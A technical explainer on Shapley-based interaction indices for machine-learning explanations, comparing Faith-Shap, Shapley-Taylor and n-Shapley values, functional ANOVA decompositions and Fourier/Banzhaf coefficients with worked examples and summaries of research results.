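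The trees may not match v, so Thies and colleagues can also estimate the remaining error from the same sample. They recommend this correction mainly for games with fewer than 30 features, because its noise grows quickly with the order of the interaction. Their accuracy tests used other indices, so the size of the benefit for Shapley-Taylor coefficients is uncertain.

The Taylor series also suggests a version of the index for continuous inputs. Sundararajan and colleagues proposed integrating the model's second derivatives, but left open whether an axiom like theirs would make the result unique. Sarpong and Commey describe Integrated Hessians, a method by Janizek, Sturmfels and Lee, as a continuous analogue.

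*Interaction Tensor SHAP* (Hasegawa and Okada, 2025) examines when exact computation is feasible. It treats the 2^d values of the game as a table and each coefficient as a weighted sum of the table's entries. If the model and the data distribution are stored as tensor trains, in which each entry is a product of small matrices, a parallel computer can find any coefficient in time that grows only with the square of log d. For general tensor networks, which can connect smaller tensors in any pattern, the problem is #P-hard, meaning at least as hard as counting the solutions of a logic problem.

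The fast result depends on the matrices staying small, but Hasegawa and Okada note that the matrices can grow exponentially with the number of features. The number of coefficients also limits the speed of any method that reports them all. With 100 features there are 5,050 coefficients at order two and 166,750 at order three.

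## Faith-Shap: coefficients of the best-fitting polynomial

As the three-feature example showed, the sum of the Shapley values of the features in a set only roughly approximates the set's value. Charnes and colleagues proved in 1988 that, with a particular weighting of the errors on different sets, no other numbers adding up to v(N) come closer. Faith-Shap, the index that Tsai and colleagues propose, extends this best-fit property to coefficients on larger sets.

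### Shapley values as a weighted least-squares fit

When v(∅) = 0, the Shapley values are the numbers φ_i that add up to v(N) and minimise

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ φ_i ]²,

where the outer sum runs over all sets S except the empty and the full set, and the inner sum runs over the members i of S. The weights are

μ(S) = (d − 1) / [ (d choose |S|) × |S| × (d − |S|) ].

The empty and the full set have infinite weight, which means that the fit must be exact there. According to Faigle and Grabisch (2019), in *Least Square Approximations and Linear Values of Cooperative Game*, Charnes and colleagues solved the problem for all positive weights that depend only on the size of a set, with the Shapley value as a special case. (Faigle and Grabisch print the weight as a binomial coefficient, d − 2 choose |S| − 1. The correct weight is proportional to its reciprocal.)

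With three features, μ(S) is 1/3 for all six sets, so this is an ordinary least-squares fit. The errors are −1, −2 and −3 for the single features and −5, −4 and −3 for the pairs, and their squares add up to 64. Giving each feature 4 instead would raise this sum to 68. The minimum is 64 because, for each feature, the errors of the sets that contain it add up to −10, so moving a small amount from one feature to another brings no improvement.

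With more features, the smallest and largest sets get the most weight. Among ten features, a set of one or nine has 70 times the weight of a set of five. The Interpretable Machine Learning lecture slides *SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanation) Values* give the usual explanation, which is that a feature's effect is easiest to study when the feature is alone or when all the others are present.

A calculation in *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) gives a more exact reason. There are far more sets of middle size than of extreme size, and membership also varies most among them, since each feature is in about half. With equal weights, the middle sizes would dominate the fit. The weights μ(S) offset both effects, so every size has the same influence. This leads to another formula for the Shapley value:

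φ_i = v(N)/d + (1/d) × Σ (average value of the sets with i − average value of the sets without i),

where each average covers the sets of one size, and the sum runs over the sizes from 1 to d − 1. For feature 1 in the example, v(N)/d is 4. Among single features, feature 1 is worth 4 and the others average 1, a difference of 3. Among pairs, both averages are 4. The Shapley value is therefore 4 + (3 + 0)/3 = 5.

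### From a linear function to a polynomial

Tsai and colleagues keep the same minimisation but let sets of up to k features have coefficients. Faith-Shap, written F_k here, minimises

Σ μ(S) × [ v(S) − Σ F_k(T) ]²,

where T runs over all non-empty subsets of S with at most k features, and the fit is again exact at the empty and the full set. At k = 1 this gives the Shapley values. At k = d the fit is exact everywhere, so the coefficients are the dividends.

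At order two, the example has coefficients of 3, 1 and −1 for the single features and 1, 3 and 5 for the pairs {1,2}, {1,3} and {2,3}. These are also its n-Shapley values. The sums for each set, compared with v, are:

| S | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v(S) | 4 | 2 | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 12 | |
| Shapley values | 5 | 4 | 3 | 9 | 8 | 7 | 12 | 64 |
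| Shapley-Taylor, order two | 4 | 2 | 0 | 6 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 12 |
| Faith-Shap, order two | 3 | 1 | −1 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 12 | 6 |

The Shapley-Taylor index is exact for single features and 2 too high for every pair. Faith-Shap is 1 too low for each single feature and 1 too high for each pair.

Other weights would give other indices, so Tsai and colleagues ask which weights are compatible with the four interaction axioms:

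- Linearity holds for any weights.
- Symmetry requires the weight of a set to depend only on its size.
- Efficiency requires infinite weight on the empty and the full set.
- Dummy restricts the weights of the sizes in between.

They prove that the only weights that satisfy all four are multiples of μ(S). The unanimity game of {1,2} with an irrelevant third feature shows how the dummy axiom restricts them. If pairs weigh twice as much as single features, the best linear fit gives features 1 and 2 a coefficient of 5/9 each and the irrelevant feature −1/9. The irrelevant feature gets zero only if the two weights are equal, as μ(S) makes them for three features. (Replacing efficiency with a condition on merged features leads to equal weights on all sets and to a different index, Faith-Banzhaf.)

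The theorem therefore has the same form as those behind the other indices, but uses best fit instead of the recursive or interaction distribution axiom. Tsai and colleagues consider best fit more natural because the Shapley value already satisfies it. A year later, in *SHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues still described the right extension of the Shapley value to interactions as an open question.

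### The formula in dividends

Let s be the number of features in S and t the number in T. Then

F_k(S) = m(S) + Σ a(s,t) × m(T),

where the sum runs over all sets T that contain S and have more than k features, and

a(s,t) = (−1)^(k−s) × [ s/(k + s) ] × (k choose s) × (t − 1 choose k) / (t + k − 1 choose k + s).

As with n-Shapley values, a set's coefficient is its own dividend plus multiples of the dividends of sets too large to have their own coefficients. If there are no such dividends, the fit is exact. At order two, a triple's dividend is multiplied by −1/6 in the coefficient of each of its features and by 1/2 in the coefficient of each of its pairs, the same as for n-Shapley values.

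The multiples depend only on the sizes of the two sets, which makes exact computation much faster. Kim and Lee (2026) use this in *TT-FSI* to compute the index for 20 features in under 10 seconds, while the existing exact methods they tested failed. The calculation still needs all 1,048,576 values v(S), and for a large model, obtaining them takes most of the computation. Thies and colleagues use the same formula in their method based on decision trees.

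For sets of exactly k features, the coefficient is also a weighted average of discrete derivatives. For pairs at order two it is

F_2(S) = ∫ 6p(1 − p) × D_S(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

where D_S(p) is again the expected derivative when every other feature is present with probability p. Unlike the Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices, Faith-Shap favours values of p near one half. With ten features, it puts a weight of 3/55 on the empty context and 3/55 on the context of all eight other features, compared with 1/9 and 1/9 for the Shapley interaction index. A pair's coefficient therefore depends mainly on what happens when some of the other features are present and some are missing. This suits an approximation of the whole game, but it gives less weight to the context closest to the input that the model actually received.

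### A four-feature game that separates the indices

Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values agree at order two as long as no set of four or more features has a dividend. The simplest game in which they differ is the unanimity game of four features. At order two, the indices divide its total of 1 as follows:

| Index | Each feature | Each pair | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-Shapley values | −1/4 | 1/3 | −1 + 2 = 1 |
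| Faith-Shap | −1/5 | 3/10 | −4/5 + 9/5 = 1 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 1/6 | 0 + 1 = 1 |

Each feature belongs to three pairs. Adding half of each pair's coefficient gives −1/4 + 1/2, −1/5 + 9/20 and 0 + 1/4, so every feature gets its Shapley value of 1/4 in all three cases. The indices differ in how well their coefficients reproduce the game:

| Number of features present | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | Weighted squared error |
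|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | |
| n-Shapley values | −0.25 | −0.17 | 0.25 | 1 | 0.146 |
| Faith-Shap | −0.20 | −0.10 | 0.30 | 1 | 0.138 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.17 | 0.50 | 1 | 0.271 |

Faith-Shap has the smallest error by construction, but its advantage over n-Shapley values is only about 6%. The Shapley-Taylor error is almost twice as large, and nearly all of it comes from sets of three features.

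The gap between Faith-Shap and n-Shapley values widens as interactions involve more features. For a dividend of 1 on ten features, Faith-Shap at order two gives 2.45 to the pairs in total and −1.45 to the single features, compared with 5 and −4 for n-Shapley values. For interactions of any size, the Faith-Shap totals stay below 3 for the pairs and above −2 for the single features, while the n-Shapley totals grow without limit in magnitude. Faith-Shap's bounded totals are a practical advantage for models with interactions among many features.

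### The 11-player game

Tsai and colleagues illustrate their index with a team of up to 11 people. Each person contributes 1, but every pair has a probability p of not cooperating, which costs p on average, and one person alone achieves nothing:

v(S) = 0 if S has at most one member, and |S| − p × (|S| choose 2) otherwise.

Tsai and colleagues argue that each person should get about 1 and each pair about −p. The Shapley values alone cannot express this. Each person's Shapley value is 0.5 when p = 0.1 and 0 when p = 0.2. The following table gives the coefficients at order two, rounded to two decimals, and adds n-Shapley values, which Tsai and colleagues leave out.

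| Index | Person, p = 0.1 | Pair, p = 0.1 | Person, p = 0.2 | Pair, p = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 0.95 | −0.09 | 0.95 | −0.19 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 0 | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| Shapley interaction index | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | −0.10 |
| n-Shapley values | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 | −0.10 |
| Banzhaf interaction index | 0.51 | −0.11 | 0.01 | −0.21 |
| Faith-Banzhaf | 1.08 | −0.11 | 1.08 | −0.21 |

Only Faith-Shap and Faith-Banzhaf come close to both expected numbers. The Shapley-Taylor index does worst. When p = 0.2, all its coefficients are zero, although every team of two to ten people has a positive value. When p = 0.1, it gives pairs a positive coefficient even though pairs cost the team money.

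The game favours Faith-Shap, however. The rule "1 per person and −p per pair" describes 2,037 of the 2,048 possible teams exactly, and the 11 exceptions, the teams of one, are the only teams that the Shapley-Taylor index uses for its single-feature coefficients. Suppose instead that each person alone is worth 1 and that every team of five is worth 1 less than the rule predicts. The Shapley-Taylor index and the n-Shapley values then give exactly 1 and −p, while Faith-Shap still gives 0.95 and −0.09 for p = 0.1. Every team size has the same influence on Faith-Shap's fit, so its coefficients are slightly wrong whichever size is the exception, whereas the other two methods can be exactly right or badly wrong.

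Their second game is similar. Members of a family can each manage a wind turbine, and the cost per turbine falls as the family builds more, so one would expect a positive interaction. The first turbine is an exception because the family already owns it. Faith-Shap gives each pair 0.07, the Shapley interaction index −0.12 and the Shapley-Taylor index −0.29. The two games show that Faith-Shap is robust to an exception at one size, but not how often real models have exceptions that matter only when a feature is alone.

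### Tests on real models

Tsai and colleagues tested their index on a BERT language model that predicts from the first two sentences of a film review whether the review is positive. They removed words to form the subsets, and fitted the order-two coefficients to 4,000 subsets per review. Some of the strongest interactions were:

| Words | Prediction for the review | Coefficient of the pair |
|---|---|---|
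| "Never", "forgot" | Positive | 0.818 |
| "headache", "instead" | Negative | 0.396 |
| "only", "good" | Negative | −0.375 |
| "appalling", "waste" | Negative | 0.357 |
| "blown", "away" | Positive | 0.283 |

"Never" and "forgot" have negative coefficients on their own, but together they make the review sound favourable. "Only" and "good" show the reverse. "Headache" and "instead" both lower the score, but their interaction is positive, so together they lower it by less than the sum of their separate effects.

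The Shapley interaction and Shapley-Taylor indices found similar pairs. Tsai and colleagues think Faith-Shap's advantage is in its coefficients for single words. A word's Shapley-Taylor coefficient only compares a review consisting of that one word with an empty review, which is a strange input for a language model. This is a good argument against using the empty context for text, but the examples don't independently test which single-word coefficients are right.

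A second test measured how many model evaluations each index needed before the average squared error of its pair coefficients fell below 0.001. It used 15-word reviews and a boosted-tree model of a Portuguese bank's 17-feature marketing data.

| Index | Film reviews | Bank marketing |
|---|---|---|
| Faith-Shap | 887 | 894 |
| Shapley-Taylor | 2,781 | 7,368 |
| Shapley interaction index | 3,960 | 10,422 |

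The differences are large, but the comparison varies both the index and the estimation method. Tsai and colleagues estimated Faith-Shap by regression and the other two indices by sampling random orderings. In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues later developed a regression method for the Shapley interaction index that clearly outperformed sampling methods on models of bike rentals and house prices. Much of the reduction in evaluations probably comes from regression, which uses every evaluation to improve all coefficients at once, rather than from anything specific to Faith-Shap.

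### The price of a best fit

In *KernelSHAP-IQ*, Fumagalli and colleagues object that Faith-Shap coefficients depend directly on the maximum order, which makes it hard to relate an explanation at one order to an explanation at the next. In the four-feature unanimity game, the coefficients are:

| Maximum order | Each feature | Each pair | Each triple | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/4 | | | |
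| 2 | −1/5 | 3/10 | | |
| 3 | 1/20 | −1/5 | 1/2 | |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The coefficient of a single feature changes sign twice before it reaches zero. Tsai and colleagues regard dependence on the maximum order as a strength, because an efficient index must divide the same total among more sets as the order rises. They are right that some change is unavoidable, but the Shapley-Taylor index is efficient with only one change per coefficient.

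The negative coefficients are harder to accept. None of the four features ever lowers the output, yet at order two each gets −1/5. The reason lies in the shape of the fitted curve. It can contain only linear and quadratic terms, and it has to stay near 0 for one, two and three features and then reach 1 for four. The best such curve dips below zero first. For any game, the order-two coefficient of a single feature is

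F_2(i) = ∫ (4 − 6p) × D_i(p) dp, for p from 0 to 1,

which follows from the dividend formula. The weight 4 − 6p is negative when p is above 2/3. Whatever a feature contributes when most other features are present therefore counts against it here, and the coefficients of its pairs compensate.

A coefficient also depends on which other sets are in the fit. If {1,2} is the only pair with a coefficient in the three-feature example, the best fit gives it 5. Its coefficient is 1 when all three pairs have coefficients, and its dividend is −2. With {1,2} as the only pair, the single features get 2.5, 1.5 and 3. Dividing the 5 equally between features 1 and 2 and adding each share to the feature's own coefficient still gives the Shapley values 5, 4 and 3. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, prove that equal division gives the Shapley values for any choice of interaction terms, and use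 this result to estimate Shapley values from a sample of subsets.

Being a best fit also distinguishes Faith-Shap less than the name "faithful" suggests. Faigle and Grabisch prove that every linear rule that assigns each feature of an additive game its own value is a least-squares solution for some quadratic measure of error. One such rule assigns each feature the value it has alone. The argument for Faith-Shap therefore depends on its particular measure of error, which compares a plain sum of coefficients with v on every subset, and on the proof that the axioms determine the weights.

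The pairwise Shapley interaction index also has a best-fit property. For games with at least four features, Fumagalli and colleagues prove that it is the solution when the Shapley values are kept fixed and the pairs are fitted to the remaining errors, with different weights. Each pair enters this fit as z_i·z_j − (z_i + z_j)/2, a game in which both features have a Shapley value of zero. The resulting approximation is given by the order-two n-Shapley values. Faith-Shap fits the single features and the pairs at the same time, so it approximates v at least as well under the weights μ(S). But in the fit of Fumagalli and colleagues, adding pairs doesn't change the Shapley values, and raising the maximum order doesn't change a pair's index. For orders above two, they support a similar result with numerical checks but have not proved it.

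## Decomposing the model itself, and the choice of value function

So far, the dividends have been numbers that belong to one input. If the input varies, each dividend becomes a function. The dividend of a set S turns into a component f_S(x_S), which depends only on the features in S, and the components add up to the model:

f(x) = Σ f_S(x_S), over all subsets S of N.

Statisticians have long fitted models of this form. A generalized additive model (GAM) of order n is a sum of components that each depend on at most n features. A GAM of order one is a constant plus one curve per feature, and a reader can plot each curve.

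### One model, many decompositions

Any function of d features is a GAM of order d, usually in many ways. The product x_1x_2 is a single pair component, but for any numbers a and b it is also

x_1x_2 = ab + b(x_1 − a) + a(x_2 − b) + (x_1 − a)(x_2 − b).

At the input (1, 1), setting a = b = 0 assigns the whole output to the pair, while setting a = b = 1 assigns it all to the constant. Choosing one decomposition requires a further rule, which a value function provides.

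Bordt and von Luxburg require that the value function satisfy v(N) = f(x) and that v(S) depend on the input only through the features in S. The baseline, marginal and conditional forms all meet both requirements. The dividends, taken as functions of x, are then a decomposition of f. Conversely, given any decomposition, one can define v(S) as the sum of the components of all subsets of S. This v meets both requirements and its dividends are the original components, so value functions of this kind correspond one to one with decompositions. For example, the formula above corresponds to the baseline value function with reference input (a, b).

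So every decomposition, even a useless one, has its own Shapley values. For example, one could assign the whole model to the component of the full set N and set all the other components to zero. Then v(S) is 0 for every set except N, and every feature gets f(x)/d, regardless of how f depends on that feature. These attributions satisfy all of Shapley's axioms for that game.

*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* extends this connection to other methods that explain a model by removing features. Each method corresponds to a decomposition and a rule for summarising it, even when its inventors were not thinking of game theory. One example is occlusion, which masks part of an image and records the change in output.

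Because f_i depends only on x_i, plotting a feature's dividend against the feature's value gives a curve. Plotting its Shapley value usually gives a cloud of points, because the Shapley value includes shares of interactions, which also depend on the other features. Bordt and von Luxburg plotted the coefficient of age in a nearest-neighbour classifier of income with ten features. The Shapley values were scattered around a trend. As the order of the n-Shapley values increased, the points moved closer to a curve, and at order ten they lay on it.

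### Baseline, marginal and conditional components

Statisticians call such decompositions functional ANOVA, after the analysis of variance. Wassily Hoeffding introduced the classical version in 1948 for independent variables. In their 2025 framework, Fumagalli and colleagues define one version for each of the three ways of replacing missing features. The baseline version requires the least computation because it needs only one model evaluation per subset, while the others average over many. If f equals its Taylor series around the baseline, f_S in the baseline version is the sum of the Taylor terms that contain every feature in S and no other features.

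The marginal and conditional versions can give very different coefficients. One example is f = x_1x_2 at the input (1, 1), where both features are standard normal variables with correlation 0.5. The average of f is 0.5. In the marginal version, x_2 still averages 0 when x_1 is fixed at 1, so v falls from 0.5 to 0. In the conditional version, x_2 averages 0.5 given x_1 = 1, so v stays at 0.5.

| Version | v(∅) | v(1) | v(2) | v(12) | m(1) | m(2) | m(12) | Shapley value of each feature |
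|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 1 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 1.5 | 0.25 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |

The marginal and conditional Shapley values agree, although the marginal interaction is three times the conditional one, because the two features are interchangeable in both games. Each feature therefore gets half of v(N) − v(∅) = 0.5. At the input (2, 1), this symmetry does not hold in both games. The marginal Shapley values are 0.75 and 0.75, while the conditional ones are 1.5 and 0. When x_1 = 2, the average of x_2 is already 1, so learning that x_2 is 1 does not change the expected output.

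The marginal dividend of feature 1 is −0.5 at every input, so it gives no information about the effect of changing x_1. It is −0.5 because the marginal average leaves out the correlation once one feature is known. The conditional dividend, 0.5(x_1² − 1), does depend on x_1.

The marginal and conditional versions are equal if the features are independent. Fumagalli and colleagues identify two other cases of equality. For a linear model, the marginal version equals the baseline version if the baseline is the feature means. All three versions are equal if the features are independent, the baseline is their means, and the model is a sum of products in which no feature is squared or otherwise transformed.

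When the features are independent, the components in both the marginal and conditional versions are also uncorrelated with each other, so their variances add up to the variance of the model's output. This is the "analysis of variance" in the name. *InstaSHAP* notes that the variances no longer add up this way when inputs are correlated. In the conditional version of the correlated product, the three components each have a variance of 0.5, for a total of 1.5, but the output's variance is 1.25.

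### The recovery theorem

Bordt and von Luxburg prove that if a model is a GAM of order n, its n-Shapley values, Shapley-Taylor coefficients and Faith-Shap coefficients of order n all equal the components f_S(x_S). The theorem requires either the marginal value function or the conditional value function with independent features.

This holds because averaging a term g(x_1, x_2) of the model over the missing features leaves a function of whichever of the two features are known. The term can therefore contribute only to the dividends of subsets of {1,2}. So no set of more than n features has a nonzero dividend, and all three indices then equal the dividends, as shown earlier. The same argument works for a fixed baseline.

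The recovered components depend on the chosen value function and may differ from the terms used to write the model. At order one they can differ only by constants, but at order two the differences can be larger. For example, the correlated product consists of one pair term, but the marginal value function gives −0.5 for each feature and 1.5 for the pair. A GAM's stored main effects can therefore differ from its SHAP interaction values even when both are correct.

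The conditional value function breaks recovery when features are dependent. As in the linear example of Kumar and colleagues, correlation then gives a model without interactions a pair component. Bordt and von Luxburg show the effect on the Shapley values for the model x_1 + x_2, where both features are standard normal with correlation ρ. The Shapley value of feature 1 is

φ_1 = (1 + ρ/2)x_1 − (ρ/2)x_2.

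It now depends on x_2 as well as x_1. With ρ = 0.8 and x_1 = 1, it is 0.2 if x_2 = 3 and 2.6 if x_2 = −3, although the model adds the same x_1 in both cases.

When features are dependent, the conditional version can also give nonzero coefficients to features that the model ignores. Fumagalli and colleagues fitted a correctly specified linear model to the function 2x_1 + 2x_2 + 2x_3 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3, with a fourth feature that has no effect. When every pair of features had a correlation of 0.9, the conditional version gave all four features similarly large individual effects. For the exact function at (1, 1, 1, 1), the conditional dividends are 6.5 for each of the first three features and 6.4 for the fourth, while the marginal dividends are 2, 2, 2.9 and 0.

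The marginal version has a different weakness: it combines known values with values of the other features that rarely occur with them. With a correlation of 0.9, an input such as x_1 = 2 and x_2 = −2 almost never appears in the data, so the model's output there is an extrapolation, but it still enters the average. The marginal version is therefore better for finding which features the model uses, provided the model's behaviour at such inputs is acceptable as evidence.

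Bordt and von Luxburg also tested whether estimated Shapley values recover a GAM's component functions. They trained a GAM without interactions on census data about commuting and explained it using KernelSHAP with its default settings. For the feature that records where a person works, the estimated values lay almost exactly on the model's own step-shaped curve. The plot covers only one feature, but it illustrates that Shapley values reproduce the height of a flat step, where the gradient is zero.

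### How much interaction fitted models contain

The same decomposition can measure how complex a model is. Bordt and von Luxburg define the average degree of interaction as the average size of the sets S, weighted by the absolute values of their components across the data. In the three-feature example, the absolute dividends add up to 16, or 32 when each is multiplied by the size of its set, so the degree is 32/16 = 2. An additive game with v(∅) = 0 has a degree of 1.

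They compared four kinds of classifier on four datasets, using the marginal value function: a GAM without interactions, gradient-boosted trees, a random forest and a nearest-neighbour classifier. The GAM was fairly accurate on all four datasets, although some model with interactions was usually slightly better on the more complex ones. Models with more interaction were not reliably more accurate. The nearest-neighbour classifier had a very high degree of interaction but tended to be less accurate than the GAM.

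A model with a high degree is not always hard to explain. For example, one can explain a nearest-neighbour prediction by showing the few training examples behind it. The degree also depends on the value function. With conditional components, the additive model x_1 + x_2 would have a degree above 1 whenever its features are correlated.

Measuring high-order components takes a lot of data. In the checkerboard test described earlier, samples of up to 1,000,000 inputs were enough to measure a third-order interaction precisely, but not a seventh-order one.

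Much of the difference comes from the alternating sum used to compute a dividend. The sum has 8 terms for three features and 128 for seven. If the errors in the estimated values are independent and similar in size, the dividend's error is about 2.8 times that of a single value for three features and 11.3 times for seven. Reaching the same precision for seven features would then take about 16 times as many samples.

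The total for each interaction order is easier to estimate than individual coefficients. For the nearest-neighbour classifier of commuting times, Bordt and von Luxburg found the small coefficients unreliable, but their bar chart of the totals was almost the same with 5,000 samples as with 133,549.

### Separating dependence from interaction

Another version of functional ANOVA, which Charles Stone developed in 1994 and Giles Hooker in 2007, avoids the false interactions of the conditional version. It requires each component to be uncorrelated with every function of a proper subset of its features. Under this condition, called hierarchical orthogonality, a pair component contains nothing that one of its features alone can predict. Components of different single features may still be correlated.

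For the correlated product, the condition gives a constant of 0.5 and single-feature components of 0.4(x_i² − 1). The pair component is what remains. At the input (2, 1), the versions compare as follows:

| Version | Constant | m(1) | m(2) | m(12) | φ_1 | φ_2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline of zeros | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Marginal | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 | 2.5 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Conditional | 0.5 | 1.5 | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0 |
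| Hierarchically orthogonal | 0.5 | 1.2 | 0 | 0.3 | 1.35 | 0.15 |

The output's variance of 1.25 now divides cleanly into 0.45 for the interaction and 0.80 for the two single-feature components together.

For the model x_1 + x_2 with standard normal features, this version returns x_1 and x_2 at any correlation except ±1. More generally, a model without interactions above order n has no components above order n, so the three indices recover its components even when the features are dependent. But v(S) is harder to interpret, because it is a sum of components and no longer describes what someone would predict from the known features. In the example, v(1) is 0.5 + 1.2 = 1.7, although the expected output given x_1 = 2 is 2.

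The decomposition also needs a restriction on how the features depend on each other. *Hoeffding decomposition of black-box models with dependent inputs* (2023) proves that the decomposition exists under two assumptions weaker than independence, one of which excludes features that are exact functions of other features. Without that assumption, the components may not be unique. For example, if two yes-or-no features always agree, their product equals each of them, so the model's effect could belong to the first, the second or any mixture of the two.

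Computation was long the main obstacle. *Tree Ensemble Explainability through the Hoeffding Functional Decomposition and TreeHFD Algorithm* (Bénard, 2025) offers a method for models made of many decision trees. A tree's output is constant within each cell of a grid formed by its splits, so its components can be constant within cells too. The method finds their values by least squares, with penalties for violating hierarchical orthogonality. Bénard proves that a feature has no component at all exactly when it has none in the marginal version, so features that the trees do not use get zero.

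Bénard tested the method on six normal features, each pair with a correlation of 0.5, and the function sin(2πx_1) + x_1x_2 + x_3x_4. The same boosted trees also served to test TreeSHAP, the standard fast algorithm for explaining trees. The mean squared errors for the component of {1,2} were:

| Method | Target version | Error |
|---|---|---|
| TreeHFD | Hierarchically orthogonal | 0.04 |
| TreeSHAP | Hierarchically orthogonal | 0.35 |
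| TreeSHAP | Conditional | 0.68 |
| TreeSHAP | Marginal | 0.77 |

TreeSHAP was not very close to any version, and the closest was one that its designers had not aimed for. The ranking varied by component, and for feature 2 alone, TreeSHAP was nearer to the marginal version. The low error of TreeHFD suggests that the trees had learned the function well, so there is reason to be cautious about treating TreeSHAP's interaction values as exact marginal or conditional components.

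On nine public datasets, components with at most two features reproduced the predictions of boosted trees with an error of at most 3% of the output's variance. The error is this small partly because hierarchical orthogonality assigns to smaller sets of features everything they can explain. A marginal decomposition of the same models may have more large interactions.

Two papers from 2026 give explicit formulas. Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Functional ANOVA Decomposition for Categorical Inputs Models*, build each component from functions of the form

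(product of one sign per feature in S) / p(x_S),

where p(x_S) is the probability of the values x_S. For each feature, the sign is 1 for one chosen category, −1 for the last category and 0 for the rest. Suppose that every combination of categories can occur. When one multiplies this function by any function of a smaller subset of S and averages over the data, the probability cancels. The signs of any feature outside the smaller subset then add up to zero, which gives hierarchical orthogonality. The weights on these functions come from a system of linear equations, which standard computers can solve exactly for up to about 10,000 combinations of categories.

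*Generalized Functional ANOVA* (Ferrere, Bousquet and colleagues, 2026) extends the method to continuous features by replacing the signs with polynomials and the probabilities with densities. It assumes that the features lie in a bounded box and that their joint density is never close to zero there. This excludes the normal variables in the example, and very strong dependence makes the assumption hard to satisfy. In the paper's experiments, the estimated single-feature components agreed closely with SHAP values overall. It is not yet known how quickly the estimates converge as the data grow.

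### Models built from components

If a model is already a sum of components, there is no need to estimate v. Mohammadi, Muandet and colleagues study such a model in *Exact Shapley Attributions in Quadratic-time for FANOVA Gaussian Processes*. A Gaussian process predicts a probability distribution for the output instead of a single number. This one has a component for every set of features, and v(S) is the sum of the components for all subsets of S. The dividends are these components, so they are uncertain too, and splitting each one equally among its features gives every Shapley value a mean and a variance.

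A model with d features has 2^d components, but the calculation does not have to list them. The formula for each set contains a product of one factor per feature, and a short recursion adds up the products for all sets of the same size, so the time per explanation grows with the square of d. With 22 features, the recursion took 0.62 seconds, while listing every subset took more than 2,600 seconds. The recursion handled 100 features in a few seconds.

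In a model of buildings' energy use, two features had similar mean Shapley values, but the value for one was far more uncertain. Mohammadi and colleagues use the distributions of these values to estimate the probability that one feature matters more than another, which a ranking by mean doesn't show.

*Fourier Analysis on the Boolean Hypercube via Hoeffding Functional Decomposition* (2025) explains that the model's components are uncorrelated with each other when the features are independent, but generally not when the features are correlated. The Shapley values are exact for the chosen components, but if the features are dependent, another valid decomposition could give different values.

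*Amortized Linear-time Exact Shapley Value for Product-Kernel Methods* (2025) applies a similar idea to models that compare an input with training examples. Each comparison is a product of similarity scores k_i, one per feature, and the prediction is a weighted sum of these products. To remove a feature, the method replaces its score with 1. If α_j is the weight of training example j, then

f_S = Σ α_j × Π (k_i − 1),

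where the sum runs over the training examples and the product over the features i in S. This value function needs neither a baseline nor a data distribution. With the common Gaussian kernel, however, a score of 1 means an exact match. A missing feature therefore counts as matching every training example at once, which no actual value can do unless all the examples share it.

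## Fourier coefficients and Banzhaf values

Fourier coefficients are the coefficients of v when it is written as a weighted sum of parity functions instead of unanimity games. They average over all contexts, whereas a dividend describes its features only in the context where every other feature is absent.

### Parity functions

The parity function of a set T is (−1)^|S ∩ T|. It equals 1 when S contains an even number of T's members and −1 when S contains an odd number. Every game is a weighted sum of parity functions in exactly one way:

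v(S) = Σ b(T) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sum runs over all subsets T of N. The weights are the Fourier coefficients,

b(T) = (1/2^d) × Σ v(S) × (−1)^|S ∩ T|,

where the sum runs over all sets S. The second formula follows from the first because two different parity functions have the same sign on exactly half of all sets, so their product averages to zero.

For a non-empty set T, b(T) is half the difference between the average of v over sets containing an even number of T's members and the average over sets containing an odd number. In the three-feature example, v averages 1.5 over the sets without feature 1 and 6 over the sets with it, so b(1) = (1.5 − 6)/2 = −2.25. A feature that raises v on average has a negative coefficient because its presence counts as −1.

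The Fourier coefficients also follow from the dividends. Let s_i be 1 if feature i is absent and −1 if it is present, so that z_i = (1 − s_i)/2. Substituting this into the polynomial in dividends and multiplying out turns z_1z_2, for example, into (1 − s_1 − s_2 + s_1s_2)/4. In general,

b(T) = (−1)^|T| × Σ m(S) / 2^|S|,

where the sum runs over all sets S that contain T. For {1,2} this is −2/4 + 6/8 = 0.25.

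| T | ∅ | {1} | {2} | {3} | {1,2} | {1,3} | {2,3} | {1,2,3} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m(T) | 0 | 4 | 2 | 0 | −2 | 0 | 2 | 6 |
| b(T) | 3.75 | −2.25 | −1.75 | −1.25 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 1.25 | −0.75 |

*SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) gives the reverse conversion, m(S) = (−2)^|S| × Σ b(T), where the sum is over all sets T that contain S. For example, m({1,2}) = 4 × (0.25 − 0.75) = −2.

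### One context or all of them

Multiplying b(T) by (−2)^|T| gives the Banzhaf interaction index, which is the average discrete derivative of T over all contexts, weighted equally. The derivative of {1,2} is −2 without feature 3 and 4 with it, so the index is 1, which equals 4 × 0.25. If every other feature is present with probability p, the Banzhaf index is the expected derivative at p = 1/2, the dividend is its value at p = 0, and the Shapley interaction index is its average over all p.

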